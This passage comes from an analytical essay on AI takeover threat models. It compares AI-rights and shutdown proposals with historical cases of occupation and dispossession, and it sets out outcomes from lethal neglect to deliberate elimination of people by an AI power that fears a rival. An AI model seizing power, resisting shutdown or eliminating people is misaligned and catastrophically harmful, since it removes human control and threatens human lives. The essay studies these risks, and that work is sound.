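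*Against Coercion* (2026) relies less on labor. It would give AI systems legal personhood and ownership of the computing power they run on and of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. AI systems would then support the legal order because it protected them from one another as well as from people. But they could also agree to respect one another's rights and leave people out. German settlers in South West Africa had property rights against one another while their government confiscated Herero land.

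*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that people could grant AI systems rights and still shut them down after due process, and that AI systems without rights might cooperate less. This conflicts with the proposal by Kulveit and colleagues to restrict AI ownership of assets, since wealth is a source of power. Which approach is safer depends on whether AI systems would be more dangerous if they had wealth or if they had nothing to lose.

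### Which parts of the history would carry over

Past rulers killed some people because they feared revolt. A power with a reliable automated army would have less to fear, so it would have less reason to kill people or to share income with them. The greatest danger may therefore come before its control is secure. Greenblatt similarly expects weaker AI systems to kill more people in a takeover than stronger ones. Soares warns that people could still threaten an AI by building a rival. A commenter on his essay replied that guarding every person with several AI police would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive.

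Food shortages caused many of the deaths under German occupation. An automated economy could probably grow far more food than people need, but people would compete with machines for land and energy, as farm horses once competed with people for cropland. Yudkowsky notes that all human bodies together use about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Farms need far more light than that, because crops turn only around 1 percent of it into food. The estimate of a billionth applies to an AI that will eventually spread through space. Owners whose machines are still multiplying on Earth would give up a much larger fraction by leaving people their farmland.

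When the war dragged on, Germany again needed its Soviet prisoners' labor and changed its policy toward them. A power that could copy its machines would probably never have to make such a change. But losing this safeguard matters less than it might seem, because the change came too late for most of the prisoners.

In one respect, the danger is probably greater than past cases suggest, because automated guards could close every road. Soldiers and police mostly obeyed orders to kill, so their consciences were a weak restraint, but there were often too few of them to close every road. That is partly why people in Kyiv and Kharkiv could still walk to the villages for flour.

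Losing its need for human labor would not by itself give a power a reason to kill. Germany fed British and American officers who did no work, and Highland landlords helped to feed tenants they wanted to be rid of. What happened to unneeded people would depend on other motives:

| Outcome | What it would take from human owners | What it would take from an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| People live | Some concern for them, or laws and voters that the owners cannot ignore | A slight preference for their survival and no urgent conflict |
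| Lethal neglect | Indifference, and control of what people live on | Indifference, and industry that makes Earth uninhabitable |
| Deliberate elimination | Hatred or fear of them | Fear that they will build a rival, or a goal that requires their deaths |

Neglect would require the least from human owners, who would only have to stop paying. It would be most dangerous for people who bought everything they needed, as most people in rich countries do. People with their own land and power supply could survive it, unless the owners wanted the land or power for themselves.

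The difference between neglect and killing would be much smaller for an AI system. If its factories overheated the planet, it might not care whether anyone survived, which would be neglect if judged by intention. But it would have foreseen the deaths and controlled everything people needed to live, and they would have nowhere else to go.
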